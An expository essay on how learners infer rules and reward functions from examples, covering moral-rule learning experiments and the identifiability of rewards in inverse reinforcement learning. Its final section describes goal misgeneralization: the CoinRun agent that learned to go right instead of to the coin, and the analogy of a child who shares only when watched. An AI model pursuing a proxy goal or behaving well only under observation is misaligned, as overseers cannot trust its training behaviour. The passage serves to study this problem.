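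The size principle, which favours rules that cover fewer cases, can conflict with Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, although *A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics* (2020) equates the two. "Steal to save a life when nothing else would save it" covers fewer cases than "steal to save a life" but takes longer to state. A learner who penalises long rules, as the simplicity priors over reward functions do, would have a reason to prefer the shorter one.

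The size principle also depends on a sensible prior. In the number game, which *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses, people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 and judge which others belong with them. If the examples are 2 and 8, the size principle favours powers of two over even numbers by (50/7)², or about 51 to 1, because the range contains 50 even numbers and 7 powers of two (counting 1). But it also favours the concept "2, 8 and nothing else" over powers of two by (7/2)², or about 12 to 1. If every possible rule has the same prior, the list of examples already seen is always the most probable rule, and the learner never generalises. Because so many candidate rules fit even one action, the learner has to start by treating most of them as very improbable.

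A learner can predict whether a new case belongs without choosing one rule, by adding up the probabilities of all the rules that cover the case. With prior odds of 10 to 1 for the broad rule, the learner above should give each of the 30 extra cases a 13.5 per cent chance of belonging.

In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) thought it far from settled that the size principle deserved the status of a law. They devised a more direct test of whether people follow the principle, and the results from a varied collection of datasets supported it. Those data concerned meaning and perception, so they do not show that people learn rules of conduct in the same way.

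### Where the examples come from

The derivation depends on the assumption that the examples come from the cases the rule covers. This is reasonable when a teacher who knows the rule picks the examples, but often wrong when an observer watches someone act.

Suppose a parent faces three emergencies in a year and steals medicine each time. The parent was responding to illness, not choosing these cases from a list of occasions for theft. In an emergency, the life-saving rule and the usefulness rule both predict theft with certainty, so the likelihood of the thefts is 1 under either rule. Three thefts are therefore no better than one as evidence for deciding between the rules, and the observer should keep their initial odds.

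How the observer learned of the thefts matters too. If the parent meets 40 tempting situations in a year and 10 are emergencies, the life-saving rule calls for theft in those 10, and the usefulness rule calls for it in all 40.

- An observer who works in a hospital pharmacy sees only emergencies. Both rules predict everything this observer sees, so the preference for the narrow rule disappears.
- An observer who reads three police reports, chosen at random from all the parent's thefts, does learn something. Under the usefulness rule, only a quarter of the thefts would be emergencies, so three emergencies out of three favour the life-saving rule by 64 to 1.
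- An observer who follows the parent everywhere doesn't need the size principle. One umbrella left by the door is enough to reject the usefulness rule.

People seem to notice how examples are chosen. The textbook chapter *Sampling assumptions* describes an experiment, published by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum in 2007, in which people learned an invented word, "wug", from example objects. They were much more likely to give the word a narrow meaning if a teacher had picked the objects than if they had picked the objects themselves. This makes sense, because a learner who doesn't yet know what "wug" means can't deliberately pick only objects that the word applies to.

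A helpful teacher does not pick at random either. According to *Sampling assumptions*, Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths proposed that a teacher chooses examples *d* in proportion to how strongly they would lead a learner to the right rule:

*P*(teacher shows *d* | *h*) ∝ *P*(learner infers *h* | *d*)^α

A larger α means the teacher more strongly favours the most helpful examples. Someone teaching the broad rule, which covers 40 cases, would want to include one of the 30 that the narrow rule leaves out. If all three examples fall among the 10 cases that both rules cover, a learner who trusts the teacher has even stronger reason to infer the narrow rule than if the examples had been chosen at random.

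### Doing and allowing

Most people take "keep your promises" to mean that they should keep their own promises, not that they must stop other people from breaking theirs. Philosophers have long argued over whether this distinction between doing and allowing is justified, and psychologists over where it comes from. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) proposed that the size principle could explain how people learn the distinction. A rule against causing an outcome covers fewer cases than a rule against causing or allowing it. If every violation a child hears about involves somebody causing the outcome, the narrower rule is more likely to be correct.

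The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. When the examples had the form "X did something that caused an outcome", participants extended the rule to other actions and other outcomes. They did not extend it to people who had failed to prevent an outcome, unless the examples included a failure of that kind. Participants inferred the narrower rule from even a single example of somebody intentionally causing the outcome.

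That last result is hard to explain by the size principle alone. One example favours the narrow rule only by the ratio between the sizes of the two rules. If the broad rule covers twice as many cases, one example moves even odds to 2 to 1 in favour of the narrow rule, which leaves a one in three chance that the broad rule is correct. People who are confident after one example must think the broad rule covers vastly more cases, or have expected a narrow rule from the start.

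Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people form an overhypothesis, a generalisation about what rules are usually like. Most rules that people learn forbid acts, so they come to expect that a new rule will too. In one study, some participants first learned three rules against producing an outcome, while others learned three rules against allowing one. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing an outcome. In another study, learning three such rules had a larger effect than learning one. In the last study, participants who read about laws that punish people even for accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents.

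A simple formula shows how this could work. Suppose a learner has no idea how common rules against allowing are, and then finds that *k* of the first *n* rules are of that kind. If every possible frequency was equally likely at the start, the probability that the next rule will be of that kind is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Suppose a learner gives a new rule a two-thirds probability of being broad after learning one broad rule, four-fifths after three, and one-fifth after three narrow rules that forbid only acts. The learner then sees one violation of a new rule, in which somebody caused the outcome. If the learner thinks the broad rule covers twice as many cases as the narrow one, this example favours the narrow rule by 2 to 1, whatever the starting probability. A learner who started at four-fifths ends with a 67 per cent probability for the broad rule, while one who started at one-fifth ends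 with 11 per cent. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same example and still disagree because they had learned different rules before.

### Rules limited to a group

Some rules apply to everyone and others only to members of a group. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested how people tell these apart. They showed 480 adults, recruited through Mechanical Turk, an island with about 100 inhabitants. In most versions, the inhabitants belonged to two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and about 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, were each picked out with the words "This is against the rule." They judged whether other islanders with ribbons were breaking the rule too.

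The researchers varied the size of the group that the four offenders came from. If Glerks make up a fifth of the island, 7 Glerks and 28 Hibbles wear ribbons. Under a rule against all ribbons, the chance that four random offenders would all be Glerks is (7/35)⁴, or 1 in 625. If Glerks are the majority, that chance is much higher. The table compares the adults' judgements with those of an unbiased model, which gives the two rules equal priors.

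| Share of the island in the offenders' group | Evidence for a group-only rule | Model's probability that the rule covers everyone | Adults who applied the rule beyond the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% | 70% |

The adults' judgements moved in the direction that the size principle predicts. Both groups wore ribbons equally often in every version, so the differences between the rows can't be explained by the view, held by some psychologists, that people automatically assume a group's habits are rules for that group alone. But in every row, people inferred the wider rule more often than the unbiased model predicted.

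Partington and colleagues conclude that people reason in a Bayesian way from a prior that favours inclusive rules. Such a prior would help explain the results, but no single prior fits all four rows. If we read the percentages as probabilities, the prior odds for the inclusive rule must be about 240 to 1 in the first row, 10 to 1 in the second, and a little over 2 to 1 in the others. People may instead have had different priors and each chosen the rule they thought more probable, but then 28 per cent of them must have favoured the inclusive rule by more than 625 to 1 before seeing any evidence. It seems more plausible that some participants did not treat the four offenders as random draws. Someone who thought the video had simply started with the Glerks would have no reason to consider how many Glerks there were.

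The researchers repeated the 20 and 80 per cent versions with 120 children. Among the seven- and eight-year-olds, 33 per cent of usable responses limited the rule to the offenders' group when that group was a small minority, compared with 18 per cent when it was the majority. The five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone in both versions. But when the children put the rule into their own words, even the younger ones showed some sensitivity to the size of the group, so the judgements alone would have understated how much they responded to the evidence.

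### Cases that no rule mentions

Each of the four rules about stolen medicine ends with "and otherwise do not steal". Few everyday rules include such a clause, so learners have to supply one. They can do so with a closure principle, which is a general assumption about cases that the known rules don't cover. The principle of natural liberty allows anything the rules don't forbid, while the principle of residual prohibition forbids anything they don't allow.

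In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus (2018) predicted that people would choose between these principles by thinking about how a teacher selects what to say. If everything were allowed unless forbidden, a teacher would have little reason to list things that are allowed. A list of permissions therefore suggests that other things are forbidden, and a list of prohibitions suggests that other things are allowed. Their experiments supported this prediction. Participants who learned one permission and one prohibition tended to infer that a new action was allowed, but they were less inclined to do so when the action might cause harm.

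*Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 80 adults, using a story about mice on a farm. Half the participants read that mice were allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and the other half read that mice must not visit them. Everyone then rated how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average rating was 1.9 after the permissions and 5.7 after the prohibitions.

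Obligations produced a less clear result. Another 40 adults read that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns. On average, they rated the permissibility of visiting the green barn at 4.0, not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5, although they tended to deny that visiting it was forbidden. Of 33 children aged four to six who heard the same rules, 23 said that visiting the green barn was not okay. Young children may be stricter than adults about anything that nobody has told them to do. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a larger study of 115 adults and 120 children, found that until about age five, children who had learned only what was forbidden were also reluctant to allow other things.

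These inferences require a teacher. A parent who steals medicine three times is not giving the observer a list of permitted thefts, so the observer can't conclude that the parent rejects every other kind. If the parent says, "I'd steal to save a life, or to feed my children," the observer has more reason to treat the list as complete, because people who explain themselves usually mention the cases that matter.

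### Rational inference or built-in bias

Some psychologists and philosophers think that people are born with a moral grammar that contains distinctions such as the one between doing and allowing. Nichols argues in *Rational rules* that people can learn these distinctions with the same general methods they use to learn anything else. The experiments support this up to a point, since they show that a learner with no innate moral grammar could arrive at narrow rules and that people's expectations about rules change with experience.

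These studies do not show that the expectations came from experience. An innate bias towards rules about acts could also weaken after three counterexamples. The adults had been learning rules for decades, so the experimenters could see a bias change but not how it began. Studies of young children help, but the five-year-olds on the island task were less sensitive to the evidence than the adults, and their tendency to apply rules to everyone might be learned or innate. Partington and colleagues leave open what kind of bias this tendency is. It might be an overhypothesis that rules apply widely, or a boost people give to the inclusive rule after seeing that it fits.

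A Bayesian model with an adjustable prior can match almost any single result. If people infer a broad rule, for example, a researcher can say that the learners' prior favoured broad rules. Such a model is more informative when researchers fix the prior in advance, or change one thing and predict the direction of the effect, as the island experiment did with group size.

May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, accepts much of Nichols's account but thinks it relies too heavily on what parents tell children. Parents say "don't lie" without listing the exceptions. Children may learn about white lies partly by noticing that nobody punishes them and that they seldom hurt the person told. May also points out that many ordinary wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. Nichols's account can allow for broad rules that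 cover these wrongs if learners get evidence of them, but a theory of moral learning has to explain both broad and narrow rules.

Some evidence supports May's point that people learn from more than instruction. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave 2,328 participants a series of realistic dilemmas in which following a moral rule led to one choice and weighing costs and benefits led to the other. Participants saw the outcome of each choice. Over 13 choices, they shifted towards whichever approach had produced better results, though nobody had told them that either approach broke a rule.

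### Whether learners find the true rule

A reasonable inference can still reach the wrong rule. In the island experiment, participants could not be right or wrong about the ribbons, because the four examples fitted both rules and the researchers compared the answers only with a model. The experiment is therefore evidence of how people infer rules, but it does not measure how often they find the rule that somebody is following.

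Accuracy depends on whether the learner's prior matches how common the rules actually are. Suppose that broad rules are 100 times as common as narrow ones, and that examples are drawn at random from the true rule's extension. A learner who starts with equal priors, sees three examples that all fall among the narrow rule's 10 cases, and applies Bayes' rule correctly will be 98.5 per cent confident in the narrow rule. But the broad rule will be the true one in 61 per cent of such cases, as the earlier table shows.

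Unrepresentative examples can also lead a learner to the wrong rule. If teachers forbid everyone to fight but notice only the boys' fights, they will scold only boys, and a child may infer that girls are allowed to fight. Partington and colleagues say troubling moral rules that apply only to some groups may be a case of "garbage in, garbage out", in which sound reasoning from bad evidence leads to bad rules.

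Finding the rule that a society enforces is also different from finding a good rule. *Learning social rules* argues that people can reflect on what a rule is for and change it if it serves that purpose badly. A law that gives the vote only to men is easy to learn from examples, but it is hard to think of a purpose for voting rights that would justify excluding women. Asking about a rule's purpose can mislead an observer, because the person observed may never have considered it. Someone who learned the voting law as a child may apply it as written all their life.

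In most of these experiments, a voice or a text told learners which acts broke the rule, but people who learn by watching others get no such labels. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) models this harder task of inferring a norm from actions alone, when the people acting might just have wanted to do what they did. Watching several people helps, because people who share a norm often have different desires. If twenty strangers all take off their shoes at a door, a house rule is a better explanation than each of them happening to want bare feet. This doesn't help much with a rule that belongs to one person. If a parent steals medicine, watching other parents may show what is normal in the neighbourhood, but this parent may be an exception.

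## Recovering a reward function by changing the situation

An observer who suspects that one parent is an exception can watch that parent in different situations, for example before and after a free clinic opens nearby. Computer scientists who study inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, have worked out how much such changes can reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't determine the reward function, so most researchers in the field assume that the agent pursues its reward rationally, or with a known kind of error, and ask how much of the reward they can then recover.

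Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that economists separately developed almost the same mathematics, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Someone who only wants to copy an agent doesn't need its reward function, but the reward function becomes useful when conditions change in an unprecedented way. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated what Danish drivers wanted from their cars and used the estimates to simulate other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most people better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

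### States, actions, transitions and discounting

A state is the situation an agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. Transitions are the probabilities of reaching each possible next state after each action. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience: the agent multiplies a reward that comes *t* steps from now by γᵗ. It tries to get the highest expected total of

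*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …

Everything here except the reward function makes up the agent's environment.

Suppose that each year Nora is in one of two states, owning a certain painting or not owning it. If she owns it, she can keep it or sell it, and if she doesn't, she can buy it or do without. Her discount factor is 0.9, so a reward of 10 next year is worth 9 to her today.

Most of the theory also assumes a form of the noisy rationality described earlier. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as usual afterwards. The agent takes *a* with probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/λ), where λ measures how random its choices are. Equally good actions are equally likely, and an agent with a λ close to zero almost always takes the best one. For Nora, λ is 1.

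Suppose an observer watches Nora for a very long time and finds that she behaves as if she tossed a fair coin each year to decide whether to sell the painting if she owns it, or buy it if she doesn't. The observer knows her discount factor and her λ, and wants to know her reward function.

### What one environment leaves open

Nora may not care about anything in this example. If every action has the same reward, she has no reason to prefer any of them and will choose at random. This is true whether the reward is 0 or 50, because adding a constant to every reward raises the value of all her options equally.

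Constant rewards are a worse problem if the agent always takes a best action. A constant reward makes every action equally good, so it fits any behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016) note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no series of experiments can rule it out. If the agent's choices are noisy, an observer can reject a constant reward once the agent clearly favours one option.

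Another possibility is that Nora cares about money. Suppose she can buy the painting for 9, sell it for 10, or keep it and rent it out for 1 a year, and that 10 next year is worth 9 to her today. If she owns it, she can sell it now for 10, or collect 1 now and sell it next year for 10. If she doesn't own it, she can spend 9 now to get 10 next year, or do nothing. In both states her options are equally good, so she again chooses at random.

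| Action | Reward if Nora is indifferent | Reward if Nora wants money |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the painting | 0 | 1 |
| Sell it | 0 | 10 |
| Buy it | 0 | −9 |
| Do without it | 0 | 0 |

The two reward functions differ by potential shaping. To shape a reward, we give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and change the reward for going from *s* to *s*′ by action *a* to

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

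In Nora's case, owning the painting has a potential of −10 and not owning it has a potential of 0. Selling it therefore adds 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 10 to her reward, keeping it adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, and buying it adds 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9.

Shaping doesn't affect the parent's choices because whatever she gains by entering a state, she loses when she leaves it, after discounting. The only amount left over is −Φ of the starting state, which she can't change. A shaped reward might include a thrill on entering a pharmacy and an equal disappointment on leaving. The parent would act as before, but an observer who inferred this reward would think that she liked pharmacies.

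Behaviour also puts no limit on the rewards in states the agent never reaches. If the parent's town has no free clinic, a reward function can give any value to robbing a pharmacy next door to a free clinic and still fit the parent's behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under the noisy model, all the ambiguity comes from shaping and unreached states. (Adding a constant counts as shaping, with the same potential in every state.) *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the shaping result to 2002 work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar.

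Watching the agent for longer in the same environment does not help with this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for rewards built from a fixed list of features, the squared error in the part of the reward that behaviour can reveal falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations do not reduce the uncertainty about the rest of the reward.

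Sometimes this uncertainty is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that an observer doesn't need to choose among the rewards that fit if they all lead to the same conclusion for the observer's purpose. An observer can predict what Nora will do next year under the same conditions without knowing whether she is indifferent or wants money, but would need to know which is true to decide whether she would like the painting's sale price as a gift.

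### Features that always occur together

Researchers often write a reward as a weighted sum of features, which are properties that a situation can have. The parent's reward for stealing something might be

*w*₁ × (saves a life) + *w*₂ × (helps a relative) − 6,

where each feature is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and 6 is the cost of committing a theft. Not stealing has a reward of 0. To keep things simple, suppose that nothing the parent does affects later choices.

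If every emergency so far has involved the parent's own child, both features have been present every time, so the observer can learn only the sum of their weights, *w*₁ + *w*₂. A parent with a λ of 1 who steals in 98 per cent of these emergencies has weights that add up to about 10. The weights could be 10 and 0, 0 and 10, 5 and 5, or any other pair with the same sum.

| Weights (life, relative) | Own child is dying | Stranger is dying | Own child wants boots |
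|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 4 | 4 | −6 |
| 0 and 10 | 4 | −6 | 4 |
| 5 and 5 | 4 | −1 | −1 |

The table shows the reward for stealing in each case. The parent usually steals when the reward is positive. With weights of 10 and 0, the parent behaves like someone who follows the life-saving rule, and with weights of 0 and 10, the parent behaves like someone who follows the family rule. With equal weights, the parent usually steals only to save a relative's life, which is a narrower rule than either.

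Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. The weights affect a choice between two courses of action only through the difference in the features they produce. In the parent's emergencies, this difference is always one life and one relative. If a new environment offers a difference that can't be made by combining differences from the old one, some weights that fit everything in the old environment will fail in the new one. With a dying stranger, the difference is one life and no relative, which reveals *w*₁ and lets the observer get *w*₂ by subtraction.

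Larian and colleagues also wrote a program that teaches a reward by choosing which environments to give examples from. In small grid worlds, learners taught this way behaved perfectly in layouts they had never seen, while learners given the same number of random examples did worse. But the program already knew the right reward, and an observer of the parent does not.

Computer systems that learn rewards from people's preferences can make the corresponding mistake. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) examined examples containing irrelevant features that are correlated with the true reward. A system trained on such examples can learn a reward that depends on those features, and pursue them when it acts.

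### Using a second discount factor or environment

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward function that fits a given policy in a given environment. They assume the noisy model, and that the observer knows λ, γ and the transitions. Choose any number *v*(*s*) for each state. Exactly one reward function then fits the policy and makes *v*(*s*) the total value of starting from *s*:

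*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that this leads to *s*′, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward function has *nk* values. The policy has only *n*(*k* − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves *n* free numbers, as many as there are states. Nora has two states and two actions, so her reward function has four values and her policy leaves two free numbers. One is a constant added to every reward, and the other is the selling price of the painting, *p*. She would toss coins at any *p*, as long as she could buy the painting for 0.9*p* and rent it out for 0.1*p*. An indifferent Nora is the case where *p* is 0.

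According to Cao and colleagues, the ambiguity arises because a choice reflects the sum of the immediate reward and the value of the future. To separate the two terms, the observer needs to see the agent, or another agent with the same reward function, in a situation where they combine differently.

Suppose Nora has a sister, Ada, with the same reward function but a discount factor of 0.5. If *p* is 10, Ada won't want to pay 9 for the painting, because selling it next year for 10 is worth only 5 to her today. If she already owns it, selling now gives her 10, while waiting a year gives her 1 + 5 = 6. Either way, not owning the painting is better by 4, so she chooses that 98 per cent of the time. For other prices the advantage is 0.4*p*, so the observer can work out *p* from how often Ada chooses to own the painting.

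Changing the transitions can also help recover the reward function. Suppose thieves start stealing half of all paintings at the end of each year. If *p* is 10, Nora now expects next year's sale to bring in only half as much, and she is better off by 4.5 not owning the painting.

| Selling price *p* | Nora chooses not to own it | Ada chooses not to own it | Nora chooses not to own it, with thefts |
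|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 88% | 90% |
| 10 | 50% | 98% | 99% |

Cao and colleagues prove that this works whenever the two environments are "value-distinguishing". For environments with discount factors γ and γ̃ and transitions *T* and *T̃*, this means that the equation

*w*(*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *w*(*s*′) = *w̃*(*s*) − γ̃ Σ *T̃*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *w̃*(*s*′)

can hold for every state and action only if *w* or *w̃* is the same in all states. Each side is the change that shaping would make to the reward in one of the environments. The condition therefore says that no change to the reward, apart from adding a constant, goes unnoticed in both. If it holds, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to a constant.

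The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, changing the transitions cannot rule out potential shaping, because shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor. Suppose Nora still tosses coins after the thefts begin. She may be indifferent, or she may want money and have insurance that pays 9 for a stolen painting, which would make all her options equally good again. An observer who allows for rewards like the insurance payment needs to change the discount factor as well as the transitions.

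### How different the environments have to be

The condition that Cao and colleagues state is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. Two environments with the same |*S*| states give the observer one linear equation for every action in every state. The unknowns are the values of the states in each environment, so there are 2|*S*| of them. The rank of such a system is the number of equations left after dropping any that follow from the others. Since nothing can reveal the constant, the highest possible rank is

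2|*S*| − 1,

and the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the system reaches it. Nora and Ada give four equations in four unknowns. The rank is 3, which is enough.

Environments that differ at random usually pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random examples with 18 states and 5 actions, and all reached the required rank of 35. Real environments are often less helpful, because they contain things the agent can't influence, such as the weather. If Nora enjoys sunny days, her enjoyment adds the same amount to every option, so it never affects what she does. Rolland and colleagues prove that when part of the state changes independently of the agent and of everything else, no number of environments is enough to recover the full reward function.

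Even when the reward function remains ambiguous, an observer may be able to predict what the agent will do. In one test, Rolland and colleagues observed agents moving around a grid while wind pushed them in random directions. After seeing agents under four patterns of wind, the researchers could work out the best policy for any other pattern. They could not determine how much reward the agents got from the wind itself, but that reward does not affect where the agents go.

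Assuming that the reward depends on a few known features can remove even this ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues also studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest as outside factors change its productivity. The model has 400 states, so full recovery requires a rank of 799, but two environments gave only 552. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and new investment), they recovered it exactly. The assumption supplied the missing information by ruling out rewards in which the firm values high productivity for its own sake.

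### Choosing which situations to observe

When observations are hard to get, it matters which situations the observer chooses. Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that no experiment can remove from ambiguity that a better experiment would remove. For example, if an agent always takes a best action, no experiment can distinguish rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The two sets differ only in their zero point and units, so Amin and Singh treat them as the same reward. If the agent's choices are noisy, the observer can also find the units, because the agent makes a mistake less often when it would lose more reward. This works only if the observer knows λ, which sets how noisy the choices are.

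Their example of the removable kind is an agent in a grid of rooms that always takes the shortest route to a place called *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at *y*, which is on the way. Moving the walls can show which. In one layout, *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, and the agent goes to *y*. If the agent's discount factor is 0.8, the seven extra steps multiply the value of *x* by 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent. The reward at *y* must therefore be at least 21 per cent of the reward at *x*.

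Amin and Singh also describe a procedure that an experimenter could use with complete control over the transitions. The experimenter first pairs the states and lets the agent choose which state in each pair to stay in. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the worst state is 30 per cent, the reward of its current state is 70 per cent of the way from the worst reward to the best. The experimenter can adjust the gambles in all the states at once. With 100 states, about 21 environments are enough to find every reward to within 1 per cent of the range.

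Experimenters don't have that much control over the situation of a parent, or even a mouse. When only a limited set of environments is available, Amin and Singh recommend choosing at each step the one guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. They tested this on 100-square mazes where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Even the best single-maze method was off by more than 5 on the reward of at least one square.

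Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for agents with noisy choices, and proved how quickly it improves. It has two phases:

1. In a warm-up phase, the observer goes through the available environments in turn, watching the agent in each, until the estimate of the reward is fairly reliable.
2. The observer then uses the estimate to work out which environment would be most informative, watches the agent there, updates the estimate and repeats.

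An environment is informative if a small change in some part of the reward would noticeably change the agent's behaviour there, and if we have learned little about that part from earlier observations. If we have seen a parent act only in emergencies involving their own child, a stranger's emergency would be much more informative than another illness in the family.

Villin and colleagues measure success by transfer error. They take a policy that is optimal for the inferred reward and calculate how much worse it does than the agent's own policy, judged by the agent's true reward. After *n* rounds, the largest error in any of the available environments is, with high probability, at most proportional to 1/*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds if the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds and the observer doesn't watch too many demonstrations per round. Adding environments lengthens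 the warm-up but doesn't change this rate.

In an environment outside the available set, there can be a further error that never shrinks, caused by parts of the reward that affect behaviour there but not in any available environment. If every available situation involves the parent's own child, choosing among them more carefully won't show what the parent would do for a stranger, and only adding a different kind of situation would.

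The biggest reduction in demonstrations came in an experiment with sets of 100 random mazes. Choosing mazes by how informative they were gave as low an error after 20 demonstrations as going through them in turn did after 100, which is the basis for the claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations. But the version that achieved this had no warm-up, so the proof does not cover it. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

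The advantage also depended on the set of environments. Choosing among them helped a good deal when some were redundant and others unusual, but made no difference when they all gave the same information about the reward. Villin and colleagues then measured the largest error in 1,000 environments that the observer had not seen. It was 0.20 for taking the environments in turn, 0.14 for the two-phase method and 0.13 for the version without a warm-up.

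The method often picked mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. These mazes are useful because an agent that wanders at random when every goal is blocked shows that it has no preference among the remaining squares. Similarly, an observer can learn something from what the parent does when there is no medicine to steal.

### What the guarantees presuppose

All these results require the reward function to stay the same while the situation changes. A parent who has been caught once may care more about avoiding prison, and Ada may not share Nora's tastes. An observer can sometimes detect such differences. If Nora tosses coins and Ada has the same reward function, Ada should sell the painting when she owns it as often as she declines to buy it when she doesn't. If she almost always sells it but declines to buy it only half the time, no single reward function fits both sisters, and the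 observer knows that an assumption is wrong but not which one.

The observer also has to know how the agent makes choices. Suppose Ada avoids the painting 98 per cent of the time, but the observer thinks her discount factor is 0.7 instead of 0.5. The observer will calculate a price of 20 when the true price is 10. An error about λ has a similar effect. If the parent's λ is 2 instead of 1, stealing in 98 per cent of emergencies means that the two weights add up to 14 instead of 10. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantee weakens gradually if the agent is less rational than they assumed, with an extra error proportional to how far its behaviour falls short of the best. This helps with small departures from the model, but it would not help with someone like Ben, who makes the same mistake every Friday. The agent must also know how its environment works, because a parent who hasn't heard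 about the new clinic will act as if it weren't there.

The assumption about which features to list bears most directly on how general the parent's rule is. Larian et al. and Villin et al. both assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the observer already has. If the list contains "saves a life" and "helps a relative" but nothing about whether a clinic is open, no set of weights can represent the last-resort rule. The method will still produce the best-fitting weights, and may give a listed feature weight that belongs to the missing one.

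An observer can avoid this by giving every combination of state and action its own feature, as Villin and colleagues did in their experiments. Any reward over those states is then possible. But each weight applies to only one case, so learning how the parent feels about stealing for one stranger reveals nothing about stealing for another. The unseen environments in those experiments had the same states as the ones used for learning and differed only in their transitions. To predict what an agent will do in a new state, the observer needs features that old and new states share, and choosing them means deciding in advance which cases count as alike.

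## Predicting agents trained where several goals coincide

Training an agent can leave the same ambiguity about what it wants as watching it does, even though the trainer chooses which behaviour to reward. Suppose two parents praise their daughter whenever they see her share her toys. She could earn all of that praise by learning to share, or by learning to share only when her parents are watching. Both rules produce the same behaviour whenever her parents are there to praise her, so the praise doesn't favour either one.

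Computer scientists train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and a program adjusts it so that it takes highly rewarded actions more often. The designers know the reward function, which is what inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover, but they don't know what the system has learned to pursue. If something else accompanies the reward in every training case, a system that pursues that other thing scores as well in training as one that pursues what the designers intended.

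### The coin experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) were the first to demonstrate this experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using neural networks that learned to play simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The training levels differed in other ways, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" therefore required the same moves in every training level.

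The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent could still get past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

Rules other than "go right" also fit this result. The agent might have been heading for a tall wall that faces left, for example, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to show that going right was the better explanation. The agent also may not have been completely indifferent to the coin. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, allowing for accidental collisions, and the trained agent missed it less often.

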